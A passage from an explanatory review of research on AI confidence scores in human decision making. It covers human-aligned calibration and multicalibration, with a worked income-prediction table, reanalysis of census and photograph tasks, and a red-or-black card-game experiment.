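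The benefit may not last, either. Participants in the exaggeration experiment never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that the scores were too high. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that confident mistakes damage trust, but they see no contradiction between the two results, partly because the exaggeration experiment did not follow people's reactions over time. If people learn to discount an overconfident score, as they did with the dots, the exaggeration will stop working.

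### Fitting the score to the person's own judgement

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) give another reason why calibrated scores can disappoint. They assume that a sensible person becomes more willing to answer "above" when either their own confidence in "above" or the AI's rises. They prove that with some calibrated scores, nobody who behaves this way can make the best possible decisions.

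In an invented example, the AI gives half of all cases a 40% chance of a high income and the other half a 60% chance. Within each half, the person leans towards "below" on half the cases and towards "above" on the rest. The table shows how many people in each of the four groups have high incomes.

| | AI's score is 40% | AI's score is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Person leans "below" | 20% | 75% |
| Person leans "above" | 60% | 45% |

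The AI is perfectly calibrated, because each column's average matches its score. But when the person and the AI both lean "above", most of the incomes are below the line. This could happen if the same misleading attribute, such as marriage, swayed them both. The best strategy is to answer "below" in that group and "above" when only one of them leans that way. This strategy is right 67.5% of the time, but nobody would use it without being told. The best strategy that looks sensible is to answer "above" unless both lean "below", which is right 65% of the time.

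Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score "aligned" if such reversals do not occur. One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the software would first ask for the person's view and then show 20%, 75%, 60% or 45%. A person who followed the displayed number would make the best decisions.

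They checked for reversals in the public data from the research on exaggerated scores, using 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the US. Census income was the worst aligned of the four tasks. In the most extreme pair of groups, the person and the AI were at least as confident of a high income in one group as in the other, but the share of high incomes in that group was about 30 percentage points lower. The city photograph task had only one small reversal, and was the only task on which people with advice did better than the AI alone. On the census task, the chance that a randomly chosen high earner received a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner was 77.3% for people alone, 79.9% for people with advice and 80.0% for the AI.

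The census reversals may be less general than they look. The researchers sorted only about 32 profiles into eight bands by the AI's score, so each band had about four. One or two unusual profiles could cause a reversal, however many participants judged them. The researchers also urge caution about their conclusions because they compared different tasks and did not vary the alignment within one.

In a later experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black, saw an AI's calibrated probability of red, and could then change their guess. To weaken human-alignment in one group, the software picked the visible cards so that, of two piles with the same AI score,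 the redder one tended to look less red.

When their first guess was not the better bet, players in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the better bet at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the poorly aligned group. But the groups had also seen different selections of cards, so the AI's scores were not the only difference. A cleaner comparison kept the poorly aligned cards and corrected the AI's scores by multicalibration, using data from 302 other players. Players then made the better bet about two percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been good or bad. The evidence for this gain was weak when the first guess had been bad.

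A similar correction for income predictions would need many first answers, with stated confidence, from people like the eventual users. It might also need regular updates, because working with an AI can pull people's confidence towards the AI's.
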